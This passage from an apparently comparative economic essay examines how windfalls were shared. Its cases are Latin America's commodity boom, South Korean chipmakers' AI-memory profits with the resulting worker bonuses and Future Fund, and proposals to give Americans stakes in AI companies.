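The poorest half's share of income grew by almost a fifth, while the richest tenth's barely fell. The average person in the richest tenth received about 26 times as much as the average person in the poorest half in 2001, and about 21 times as much in 2015. If everyone within each of the three groups had the same income, the Gini would have fallen from 0.578 to 0.552. That is less than half the fall in the surveys, but the comparison is rough because the two sources define income differently.

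Both results can therefore be right. Wages, pensions and benefits, which surveys record fairly well, became more equal. But surveys record income from property badly, and property owners kept their large share of a growing economy. Brazil had also exempted dividends from income tax in 1996 and did not tax large ones again until 2026. Part of the fall in inequality shown by the surveys also came before 2006, when the data of Souza and colleagues begin.

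*More unequal or not as rich* (2022) found much the same pattern in ten countries. National accounts include a large amount of income that households don't report in surveys. Either that income goes mostly to rich people whom the surveys miss, and the region is more unequal than it looks, or it doesn't exist, and the region is poorer than official figures indicate. If the income is real, inequality clearly fell among the bottom 99%, but overall inequality in the largest economies stayed flat or rose once the top 1% and income from capital were properly included. Taxes and cash benefits had little effect on this result, but counting the value of public services such as schools and health care changed it considerably.

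Researchers do not agree on how to assign the missing income. A review of 22 methods, cited by ECLAC, found that they produce substantially different levels of inequality. But the disagreement is mostly about incomes at the top of the distribution, and it casts little doubt on the gains of the poor.

### After prices fell

Commodity prices dropped sharply after 2014, and Brazil went into a deep recession. In most countries the fall in inequality slowed, but inequality did not return to its old level, as it should have if the boom had been the main reason for the fall. According to ECLAC, the average Gini fell by 0.8% a year between 2010 and 2014 and by only 0.3% a year from then until 2021, with a rise during the pandemic. It then fell by 1.3% a year between 2021 and 2024 in the 12 countries with recent data. Of the 16 countries ECLAC follows over the whole decade, only Colombia, Panama and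 Uruguay were more unequal at the end than in 2014, and only slightly.

The World Bank's regional Gini fell 2.3 points between 2016 and 2024, to 49.1 on a scale of 100. The Bank treats the whole region as one country, so its figure also includes the gaps between richer and poorer countries. Its 2024 level therefore doesn't show a lack of progress since the late 2000s.

The gains against poverty have lasted best. *La pobreza en Latinoamérica cae al 24.4 % en 2025* (Diario Libre, 2026) reports that 24.4% of Latin Americans were poor in 2025 by ECLAC's measure, the lowest share on record. Without pensions, the poverty rate among older people would be 41.8% instead of 10.4%. The World Bank attributes more than a third of the fall in poverty between 2016 and 2024 to jobs and pay, and about a quarter to public transfers. It thinks higher minimum wages in the largest economies may have helped. Mexico's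 minimum wage has more than doubled after inflation since 2018, without a commodity boom to fund the increase.

Countries that had relied most on the windfall did worse. Bolivia's gas production has fallen since the mid-2010s, and the government used up most of its foreign currency reserves trying to keep fuel cheap and the exchange rate fixed. Its Gini rose from 0.417 in 2021 to 0.436 in 2023, before the worst shortages of fuel and dollars. Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters, and millions of people left. ECLAC's averages exclude Venezuela, so they make the aftermath of the boom look better than it was.

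### Is Scheidel right to discount it?

Scheidel acknowledges this peaceful fall in inequality but considers it modest and doubts it will last. He is largely right about its size. The region remains one of the most unequal in the world, and the share of national income going to Brazil's richest tenth fell by only 1.6 percentage points in 14 years, compared with almost ten points in Sweden between 1907 and 1920. *Latin American Inequality* also gives Scheidel some support, because the region missed the levelling seen almost everywhere else between 1913 and the 1970s. Latin America stayed out of most of the fighting in those years. Its high inequality in 2000 also left more room for an easy fall.

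His doubts about whether the fall in inequality would last now look too strong. He published the book in 2017, when the fall had slowed and Brazil had just been through a recession. The region has since had years of weak growth and a pandemic, yet survey inequality is lower than at the end of the boom. The top 1%'s share has fallen too, from 20.1% in 2014 to 17.9% in 2023 on ECLAC's average of estimates that include tax data. That drop of about 11% is close to the smallest that Roine and Waldenström's comparison shows for countries at war between 1939 and 1945. However, the estimates for several countries rely on a lot of guesswork, and the Gini calculated from the same data fell by only 1.3%.

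Inequality fell most in Bolivia, where the Gini dropped by about 0.14 in 12 years, more than twice as much as in Brazil. But protesters had overthrown two presidents in Bolivia, so Brazil is better evidence for peaceful sharing. Brazil's smaller fall, though, left the rich with almost as large a share as before.

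## South Korea's profits from AI memory chips, 2025 and 2026

South Korea's windfall also came from a jump in prices, in this case the price of the memory chips that AI systems need. Unlike the windfalls from Latin America's gas and copper, it went first to two private companies, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics. Their staff, their shareholders and the government have since argued openly over who should get it, so this is the first large AI windfall whose division the public could follow step by step.

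AI processors calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so their makers surround them with high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips linked by thousands of connections. It uses about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so ordinary memory ran short too as factories switched over. SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make most of the world's supply of both kinds. A new factory takes years to build, so prices rose steeply.

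SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and made an operating profit of about 47 trillion in 2025. It made 60.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Samsung made 89.5 trillion won in the same quarter, all but 0.3 trillion of it from chips, according to Kwon and Hwang's *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'* (2026).

Much of this profit is economic rent, because the companies would have kept making chips at far lower prices. Rivals can build chip factories, though not oil fields, so the rent should shrink as new factories open. Until then, memory buyers are paying for the windfall rather than sharing in it, because phones and computers use the same scarce chips.

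### A tenth of the profit for the staff

In September 2025 SK hynix agreed with its unions to set aside 10% of its operating profit for staff bonuses each year for ten years. It also dropped the limit on bonuses, which had been ten months' base pay.

Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, gives an expected operating profit of 250 trillion won for 2026 and a workforce of about 35,000:

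250 trillion × 10% = 25 trillion won

25 trillion ÷ 35,000 = 714 million won each.

Newspapers usually round this to 700 million won, or about $500,000. Some reports give the same 700 million for 33,000 employees, but 25 trillion divided by 33,000 is 758 million, so the larger workforce fits better. Either figure is an average before income tax and depends on a profit forecast. The same formula produced less than a fifth as much for 2025 and would have produced nothing in 2023.

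SK hynix's bonus is a percentage of profit, so the workers share the risk of a bad year and gain far more from a good one than they would from a fixed raise, such as the 4 cents an hour that General Motors added each year.

More of the profit goes to tax than to bonuses. The estimate below applies South Korea's top corporate tax rate of 25% to profit after bonuses and ignores deductions, which are large for companies that build factories.

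| Who receives SK hynix's expected 250 trillion won | Trillion won | Won per person |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, before income tax | 25 | 714 million |
| The public, through corporate tax | up to 56 | up to 1.1 million |
| The company and its shareholders | at least 169 | |

Some of the last row also reaches ordinary South Koreans, because the national pension fund held roughly 7% of both chipmakers in 2025.

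### Samsung settles on the eve of a strike

Samsung's unions demanded larger, uncapped bonuses for the chip division, like those SK hynix had given its staff. In March 2026 their members voted to strike, and on 23 April about 40,000 of them rallied outside the company's factory in Pyeongtaek.

Samsung and the union reached a deal on the night of 20 May, a day before up to 48,000 workers were due to walk out. Samsung agreed to a special bonus funded by 10.5% of the chip division's results, as Park (2026) reports in *AI 호황에 성과급 눈높이도 '쑥'*. Some English-language reports say 10.5% of Samsung's operating profit, which was almost the same amount because chips earned nearly all of that profit at the time. The company pays this bonus entirely in its own shares. Staff in the memory business could expect up to 600 million won each for the year. Over 70% of voting members backed the deal, according to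 news reports, though the union's leader later told parliament it was 80%.

SK hynix then proposed paying up to 70% of its bonuses in shares too. Its unions objected that the company had promised cash a year earlier and that shares can fall. SK hynix's share price fell from a peak of 2.919 million won on 22 June to 1.5 million on 19 August, as investors worried that spending on AI might be near its peak. A worker who received 420 million won in shares on 22 June would have had about 216 million won by 19 August.

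SK hynix union negotiators accepted a bonus paid 60% in shares and 40% in cash on 20 August, along with a 6.3% pay rise. Five days later the production workers rejected the deal by 7,535 votes to 7,510, according to *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses* (Nam, 2026). The company held more than 60 briefings for staff and raised the cash portion to half. On 16 September 57% of voters approved the revised deal, which also lets the company postpone up to 3% of wages in a year when it makes a loss.

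Paying staff in shares makes them part-owners, as Rudolf Meidner wanted for Swedish workers, but on very different terms. Half of a 25 trillion won pool would buy roughly 1% of SK hynix a year at the August share price. The shares belong to individual employees, who can sell them, so employees will probably never accumulate enough to control the company. That may be why management proposed paying in shares, whereas Swedish business fought Meidner's plan for years.

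### Why the companies agreed

Chip factories are among the most automated in the world, but they still need engineers and technicians to keep the machines running and trace the faults that ruin chips. In April the Samsung union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, said an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won in operating profit (Kwon 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*). The chip division was earning almost 1 trillion won a day in the second quarter, so Choi's figure assumes the strike would have stopped production completely.

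Even that loss would have been smaller than the bonuses, since 10.5% of a year's profit is 38 days' worth. Samsung probably also settled because customers let down by a strike could have turned to SK hynix, and its engineers, who knew what SK hynix was paying, could have left to work there.

SK hynix's bonuses are enormous mainly because the company has so few employees. It expects to earn about 7 billion won ($5 million) for each one, so even a modest percentage is a large sum per person. American firms with valuable patents passed on about 30% of the extra income to their workers, three times the percentage that SK hynix pays.

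The bargaining was peaceful, since neither company faced any prospect of revolution or serious disorder. But it worked because the staff could halt valuable production by refusing to work. Iran's oil workers had the same kind of power in 1978, though most South Koreans do not have it over the chipmakers.

### Samsung's other divisions and the subcontractors

Samsung's phone, television and appliance workers each received a settlement payment of 6 million won, a hundredth of what a memory worker could get. The union with many members in those divisions had no seat in the joint negotiations, and it planned protests near the chairman's home in September. The largest union, which had negotiated the deal, then lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of employees (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

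The other divisions have a reasonable claim to more. In 2023 the chip division lost about 15 trillion won, yet its staff got a 4% pay rise and the company invested about 50 trillion won in it. Woo Jae-jun, an opposition member of parliament, suggested that profits from phones and appliances had helped pay for this. Choi replied that chip workers had gone without bonuses that year, and that whether to keep investing was up to management.

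The bonus deals give nothing to the subcontractors' employees who clean, maintain and supply the factories. Choi said he would consider their contribution in the 2027 talks. A law in force since March 2026 gives subcontracted workers wider rights to bargain with the large company they ultimately work for, so they may not have to rely on Samsung's unions.

The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, proposed "social solidarity wages", inspired by Nordic models, to spread some of the profit to smaller firms. Sweden's unions had kept pay similar across firms from the start. In Korea, bonuses tied to each employer's profits widen the pay gap between firms, and solidarity wages are meant to narrow it afterwards.

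Employers object to both steps. The Korea Enterprises Federation told its members that collective bargaining should not cover how profits are distributed. Kim Gi-seung, an economist quoted in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung 2026), says current law does not let an outsider decide what a firm's workers should get. Other critics ask how anyone would define an "excess" profit, and why chipmakers should share theirs when oil refiners kept the gains from earlier booms.

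### Demands at Hyundai, the shipyards and Micron

Unions elsewhere soon asked for a percentage too. By July 2026, workers at Hyundai Motor had held a three-day partial strike for bonuses of up to 30% of the group's profit. Unions at the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the telephone company LG Uplus wanted at least 30% of operating profit, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korean unions push for higher payouts after Samsung's US$400,000 bonus* (2026). Thousands of employees of Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging service, had gone on strike for the first time. Few of these companies had an AI windfall, and giving up 30% of an ordinary profit would strain a carmaker much more than the 10% share strains SK hynix, whose profit is extraordinary.

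The demands also spread to Taiwan, where Micron employs about 15,000 people. Micron made a net profit of $28.2 billion on sales of $41.5 billion between March and May 2026. Its two Taiwanese unions compared their bonuses with those in South Korea and asked for a one-off payment of 83 months' salary, followed by 15% of operating profit every year. In September Micron offered special cash bonuses of up to NT$1 million (about $31,000) per employee. The unions refused because they wanted a lasting formula for bonuses.

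At Micron's Taoyuan plants in Taiwan, 1,994 union members voted in early October to authorise a strike. The union at Micron's larger Taichung site signed an agreement on 21 October without disclosing its terms. The Taoyuan dispute was still unresolved that day, and the union there had called a one-day strike for 22 October, according to *Micron's Taichung union deal eases Taiwan DRAM strike risk* (Han, 2026).

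By then South Korea's government had made the chipmakers' deals harder to copy. On 3 September the labour ministry issued guidelines under which unions may bargain and strike over bonuses, but not over a demand for a fixed percentage of sales or profit. The ministry reasoned that companies also need their profits for investment, research and shareholders, so unions and managers can't settle such a demand between themselves. The labour minister said Samsung's planned strike could have been illegal under the new rules (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*).

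The ministry's guidelines don't affect existing agreements, so chip workers, the best-paid group, keep their percentage bonuses while everyone else loses the right to strike for them. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions called on the ministry to withdraw the guidelines, arguing that it can't restrict a constitutional right this way (Park, 2026, *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만*).

The guidelines also bar strikes against a company's decision to adopt AI. Unions may bargain only once that decision leads to definite plans for job cuts or other changes to working conditions. So workers who have bargaining power because companies need them will have little say over the technology that could replace them.

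A group of shareholders has also sued SK hynix's chief executive, arguing that he needed shareholder approval to link bonuses to operating profit.

### The Future Fund

The government expects the two chipmakers to pay about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then the president's policy chief, proposed a "national dividend" that would distribute some of the extra tax revenue to all citizens. President Lee Jae Myung told *The Economist* that a form of basic income could be a useful option. The finance minister preferred a sovereign wealth fund, and the budget ministry wanted a fund of its own.

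The president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced the winning plan on 5 July, a "future response fund" that would invest the money in industry and support for young people. It is now usually called the Future Fund. Yi (2026), in *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*, quotes Kang as warning against spending the money "carelessly at this critical moment".

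The fund is to receive most of its money from tax revenue above a benchmark, which is based on average growth over the past ten years. Suppose, in round numbers, that the state collected 400 trillion won last year and revenue has grown by an average of 5% a year. The benchmark is then 420 trillion won, and if the state collects 580 trillion, the fund gets 160 trillion. The government can draw on the fund in weak years.

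In September the government proposed starting the fund with 162.3 trillion won and spending 45.4 trillion of that in 2027. Parliament's budget office found that nearly half the spending would go to recurring programmes such as child allowances and a basic income for farming and fishing communities. The Korea Herald's *Future fund's misuse* (2026) called the fund a "piggy bank" and objected to grants of 1 million won for newlyweds. But child allowances share the windfall more widely than subsidies for AI companies would. The stronger objection to the allowances is that they will still need money after the boom ends.

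The main opposition People Power Party wanted to use the revenue to repay government debt. It also complained that the plan cut grants to local governments and gave ministers too much freedom to change the fund's spending. The two parties compromised on 2 December. The government may now change spending by up to 20% without parliament's consent, instead of 30%, and may use spare money to redeem its bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Planned spending for 2027 fell to 39 trillion won. Parliament passed the budget that night by 181 votes to 34.

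The fund should start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won, including 39.2 trillion that the ministry expects to add from tax revenue above this year's forecasts, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). That is about 3.9 million won, or $2,900, for each resident. Spending 39 trillion in the first year would use 19% of the fund, whereas Norway aims to spend 3% of its fund a year. Unless the boom keeps refilling it, the Future Fund is therefore closer to a reserve for a few years of extra spending than to a permanent endowment.

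### The K-Bonus and Taiwan's cash payment

The boom has not made most South Korean households better off. In the third quarter of 2026, household income rose 0.8% from a year earlier but fell 2.1% after inflation. Retail sales dropped 4.2% in October, the steepest monthly fall since July 2020, and youth employment had fallen for 49 months in a row.

Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party, responded on 30 November by suggesting that the government use excess tax revenue for a national dividend, or "K-Bonus". The party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, said that tax revenue was growing largely because of two companies and that the money was not reaching ordinary people.

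Kwon pointed out that the government has discretion over about 20% of the Future Fund's spending. That would be 7.8 trillion won, or about 150,000 won ($114) per person. An average SK hynix bonus is more than 4,000 times that per-person amount. According to Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute, quoted in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026), even this payment would need another vote in parliament, on a supplementary budget, because the 20% rule covers only programmes already in the fund's plan.

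The People Power Party called the K-Bonus an attempt to buy votes and "a bill sent to future generations". It also argued that handing out cash would push up prices when the central bank had already raised interest rates three times since July to fight inflation. That is a fair concern about a large payment, but 7.8 trillion won is less than 1% of the 2027 budget. In early December the K-Bonus still had no legislation or funding.

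Taiwan had already made such a payment. Its tax revenue for 2024 exceeded the budget by more than NT$500 billion, partly because AI chips had done much to raise company profits and the stock market. In 2025 the opposition parties, which controlled parliament, pushed through a payment of NT$10,000, about $325, to every citizen. The government had at first objected because it wanted to spend the money on other priorities. Payments began that November and cost about NT$236 billion, less than half of the surplus.

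Taiwan's payment was nearly three times the K-Bonus that analysts have discussed, and it required no strike or threat of unrest. But Taiwanese citizens will get another payment only if parliament votes for it, while SK hynix's staff have a contract for 10% of the profits until 2034.

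## Plans to give the American public a share of AI companies

South Korea's Future Fund will invest tax revenue from profits that the country's chipmakers have already earned. Most of the American plans of 2026 would instead give the public shares in AI companies, some of which still lose money. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law to carry out these plans, no company had handed over shares, and no American had received a payment from them.

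| Whose plan | Who gives up what | Who would hold it | Who would receive money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Owners of large AI companies lose half their stake | A federal fund with its own commission | Everyone in the country, through cash and public services |
| OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT | AI companies donate a small stake, perhaps 5% | A public fund or personal investment accounts | All citizens |
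| Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic | Founders and companies donate what they choose | Possibly children's investment accounts | Account holders |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival | Companies or investors pay more tax | The government, or people's own accounts | Mainly people who lose work to AI |

President Trump has supported the idea of a public share without settling on a plan.

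### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Each company would have to give the Treasury new shares until the Treasury owned half the company.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each. It would issue another 100 and give them all to the Treasury. If investors still thought the whole company was worth $1,000, each share would be worth $5, and the private owners would have lost half the value of their shares. The company would pay no cash. Firms that also have other businesses, such as Google, would get 90 days to split off the AI part.

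The president would nominate seven commissioners to run the fund, choosing from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put directors on each company's board. Those directors could place public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Like Meidner's plan for Swedish unions, the bill would transfer control as well as income, but it would do so at once rather than over decades.

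Each year the fund could pay out 5% of its average value, minus its running costs, for cash payments, health care, education and housing. Congress would first have to approve the spending and decide how to divide it, so the bill does not guarantee anyone a cash payment.

### Smaller stakes that companies would donate

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, first published in April 2026, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" for all citizens. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy. It would therefore depend less on AI share prices than Sanders's fund would. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the document does not commit the company to giving anything.

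By early July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the government 5% of the company, with other leading AI companies doing the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary".

Altman had once proposed giving up much more. Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, describes Altman's 2021 plan for large companies to contribute shares equal to 2.5% of their market value every year, for the benefit of all adults. After *n* years, the original owners would have kept

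0.975^*n*

of the company, which falls below half in the 28th year. A single transfer of 5% equals about two years of that levy. When Altman met Sanders in June 2026, he supported public ownership in general but rejected the 50% figure, according to Fortune (2026).

Gerstner wants the donations to come from founders as well as companies. He suggested using "Trump accounts", according to a Financial Times report reproduced by Awesome Capital (2026). The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the child can withdraw the money at 18. But the accounts must hold funds that track the whole stock market (Fortune, 2025), so Congress would have to change that rule, or someone would have to sell the donated AI shares first. Adults who lost their jobs to AI would get nothing directly.

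Trump took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that a public stake would make Americans partners in AI and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). This surprised some of the companies. The government had already negotiated a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, as Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) notes, so there was reason to take the suggestion seriously.

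His cabinet disagreed about who should hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. The accounts would give children their own property, whereas a fund would let future politicians decide who gets the money, as in Alaska.

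### Taxes instead of shares

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei starts with measures to keep people in work, such as wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects many people to need long-term income support. A universal basic income could provide it, paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell shares and other assets. He also mentions universal capital accounts but gives no amounts or tax rates, and he does not propose transferring shares to a public fund.

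Amodei's larger payments would therefore begin only after AI had done lasting damage to employment, whereas Sanders would transfer the shares now. Taxes would also leave the present owners in control, though Norway's oil taxes suggest that the public's share would not have to be small.

### What a stake would pay

Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that half of the companies was worth $7 trillion in June. All of them together would then be worth $14 trillion. If the public owns a fraction *s* of companies worth *V*, and the fund pays out 5% a year to *N* people, each person receives

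0.05 × *s* × *V* / *N*.

The table uses a population of 342 million, ignores the fund's costs, and assumes that Congress spends the whole payout on equal cash payments.

| | Value of the stake | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies, at June prices | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Half, if share prices fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |
| Half, if share prices double | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,047 |
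| 5% of the companies, at June prices | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 5% of a single company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |

A fall in share prices would reduce the payment quickly, because the bill averages over only one year, whereas Alaska's formula averages over five. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lose value. The Treasury would have spent nothing on the shares, but as half-owner it would bear half of any fall in their value.

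The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the fund would have to rely mainly on dividends. Large technology companies usually pay dividends of less than 1% of their market value a year. If the AI companies paid 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $102 per person, a tenth of what Sanders's office suggests. The fund's directors could press for higher dividends, but that would leave the companies less to invest. Fortune (2026) also lists the source of the government's income among the questions that supporters of public stakes need to answer.

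### Little profit to share so far

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, not money spent running the business.

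Even a very high tax on Anthropic's profits would probably have raised nothing that quarter. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so it may have little to hand out even once it is steadily profitable.

Some companies that supply AI developers, such as SK hynix and Samsung, are already making enormous profits. A tax on AI developers alone would miss these suppliers, but Sanders's bill includes makers of AI chips, so his fund would own part of the American ones. Amodei's other suggestion, a higher capital gains tax, could raise money before AI developers make a profit, because early investors can sell their shares at a large gain while a developer is still losing money.

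### The cost to investment

Sanders calls his levy a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever a company issued shares. Suppose the Treasury owns half of a company worth $1 trillion, and investors buy $100 billion of new shares. The company would then have to give the Treasury enough new shares to keep its stake at half.

| Value of each group's shares, in billions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
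| Treasury | $500 | $550 |
| Earlier private owners | $500 | $450 |
| New investors | $0 | $100 |
| Whole company | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Raising $100 billion costs the earlier private owners $50 billion. The same rule applies when a company pays its staff in shares. Companies could borrow rather than raise money from investors, or build fewer data centres. The rule imposes a serious cost on firms that depend on investors' money, and a single donation of 5% would avoid most of that cost.

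The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, warns that government directors would slow innovation, and analysts quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill would generally still treat a company as American after a move if its owners stayed the same, unless it did substantial business in its new country. The bill could not stop people from founding new AI companies abroad.

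### The government as owner and regulator

OpenAI offered its 5% stake days after Washington delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict the company's models. Zuckerman (2026) argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

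A public dividend would spread this conflict of interest to voters. If a new safety rule reduced AI share prices by 10%, the $1,023 payment would fall by about $102, and voters might blame the rule. Sanders instead expects the public to use its votes to slow AI down. His bill lets the fund's directors put safety before profit, but doing so at shareholders' expense would reduce the dividend.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with a stake in these companies would have a reason never to let them fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, although Congress could still find the money elsewhere. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

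Norway both regulates Equinor and owns most of it, so the conflict of interest between regulating a company and owning it is not always disastrous. But because Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad, a strict rule for the North Sea would barely affect the fund's value.

### Is AI like oil?

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, replies that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. One important difference is that they already have owners, unlike Norway's oil before it was discovered. Sanders's fund would also be far riskier than Norway's because it would hold only AI companies.

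The bill's rationale is that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations. This is a reasonable argument for some public claim on the profits, but not for setting the claim at exactly half or for making a chipmaker that trained no models owe the same share as OpenAI. People all over the world wrote the training material, but the fund would pay only people in the United States.

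The case for sharing does not depend on the comparison with oil, because elected governments, including Sweden's, have long taxed profits from sources they never owned.

### What Americans told pollsters

In June the research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults and found that 69% supported the stock transfer, according to a July report by Tilo (2026), *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. Diamant paraphrases the question as being about "requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund". Support was 64% when the pollsters linked the proposal to Sanders.

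The result suggests that most voters do not consider half the stock too radical a share. It is weaker evidence that they would support the whole bill, with its commissioners and forced break-ups. In the same survey, only 49% wanted the government rather than technology companies to have the final say on safety standards. Americans also have not yet heard a long campaign against the plan, like the one Swedish employers paid for against wage-earner funds.

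### Promises to give the money away

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *The Windfall Clause*, which proposed that AI companies voluntarily sign contracts to share very large profits. In their example, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

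World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company earning $200 billion a year would pay 1% of $80 billion, or $0.8 billion. A company earning $2.4 trillion would pay about $251 billion. The clause was therefore designed for a windfall much larger than today's. It would legally bind any company that signed it, but no leading AI company has announced signing it.

OpenAI did adopt a similar limit in 2019. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. It removed the cap in an October 2025 restructuring that gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company.

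That stake is the most secure of these promises, because the foundation legally owns it and must use it for charitable purposes. According to the Financial Times report, the foundation has more than $200 billion in assets, most of it unspent. Dividing that equally would give each American a one-time payment of about $585, but the foundation has no duty to pay the public in cash, and its board chooses what to support.

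Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Each pledge appears to be a personal promise that nobody could enforce in court. The founders can choose the recipients and give away the shares without losing control of the company. American tax law generally lets people donate shares to charity without paying capital gains tax, so some of what charities gain would otherwise have gone to the government.

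### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Sanders's bill expires with the old Congress, so he will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call (2026) had judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans were in charge. The bill may now get a hearing, but to become law it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump has supported public stakes only in general terms, and the companies have discussed giving up stakes of a few per cent, so a small voluntary transfer looks more likely than a law taking half.

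Mueller (2026) reported in October that progressives were already considering how to use government stakes in companies for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind (*Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

Fortune (2026) connects the politicians' interest to a wave of hostility towards AI, including an attack on Altman's home in April. One attack does not amount to a real prospect of revolution, so a transfer made under these conditions would count as peaceful sharing. According to Semafor, Trump's stated reason was that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from it.

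Waiting could make a large transfer harder. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI is preparing to do the same. Once pension funds and small investors own those shares, a levy of half the stock would take money from them as well as from founders and early investors.

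## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Congress has passed none of the American plans, and South Korea's Future Fund has yet to start, so two of the nine cases are unfinished. In the table, oil under unelected governments takes two rows because the Gulf monarchies and Equatorial Guinea used the money differently. Each delay runs from the start of the gain to the event named beside it. The events are of different kinds, so only large differences between delays mean much.

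| Case | Source of the gain | Legal owner | Government | Did owners need many workers? | Main channel | Delay in years | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe after the Black Death | More land per survivor | Lords, the Church, some peasants | Mostly unelected | Yes | Wages, then land ownership | Under 10, to higher wages | Violent shock |
| Britain, 1770–1914 | Steam and machinery | Private firms | Elected by a few, later by most men | Yes | Wages | About 60, to steady wage growth | Neither for wages, credible threat for the 1832 act |
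| Sweden, 1900–1992 | Industry | Private firms | Elected, with extra votes for the rich until 1918 | Yes | Wages, then taxes | Up to 30, to a lower top share | Credible threat in 1918, neither for most later reforms |
| United States | Mass production, then computers | Private firms | Elected | Yes | Wages, then mainly lower prices | About 30, to narrower pay gaps | War in the 1940s, neither since |
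| Norway, Britain and Alaska | Oil | The state | Elected | No | Taxes and public spending, cash in Alaska | 5 to 15, to oil taxes or dividends | Neither |
| Gulf monarchies | Oil | The state, under a ruling family | Unelected | No | Public jobs, services and subsidies | Under 10 in Oman, to new schools | Credible threat in Oman in 1970 and Saudi Arabia in 2011 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Oil | The state, under a ruling family | Unelected | No | Little sharing | Over 20 and still waiting | Neither |
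| Latin America, 2000–2014 | Commodity prices | States and private firms | Mostly elected | Few in mines and oil fields, many elsewhere | Wages, pensions and benefits | Under 5, to lower survey inequality | Neither in Brazil, credible threat in Bolivia |
| South Korea (unfinished) | AI memory chips | Private firms | Elected | A few skilled ones | Bonuses and taxes | Under 2 for staff, fund due in 2027 | Neither |
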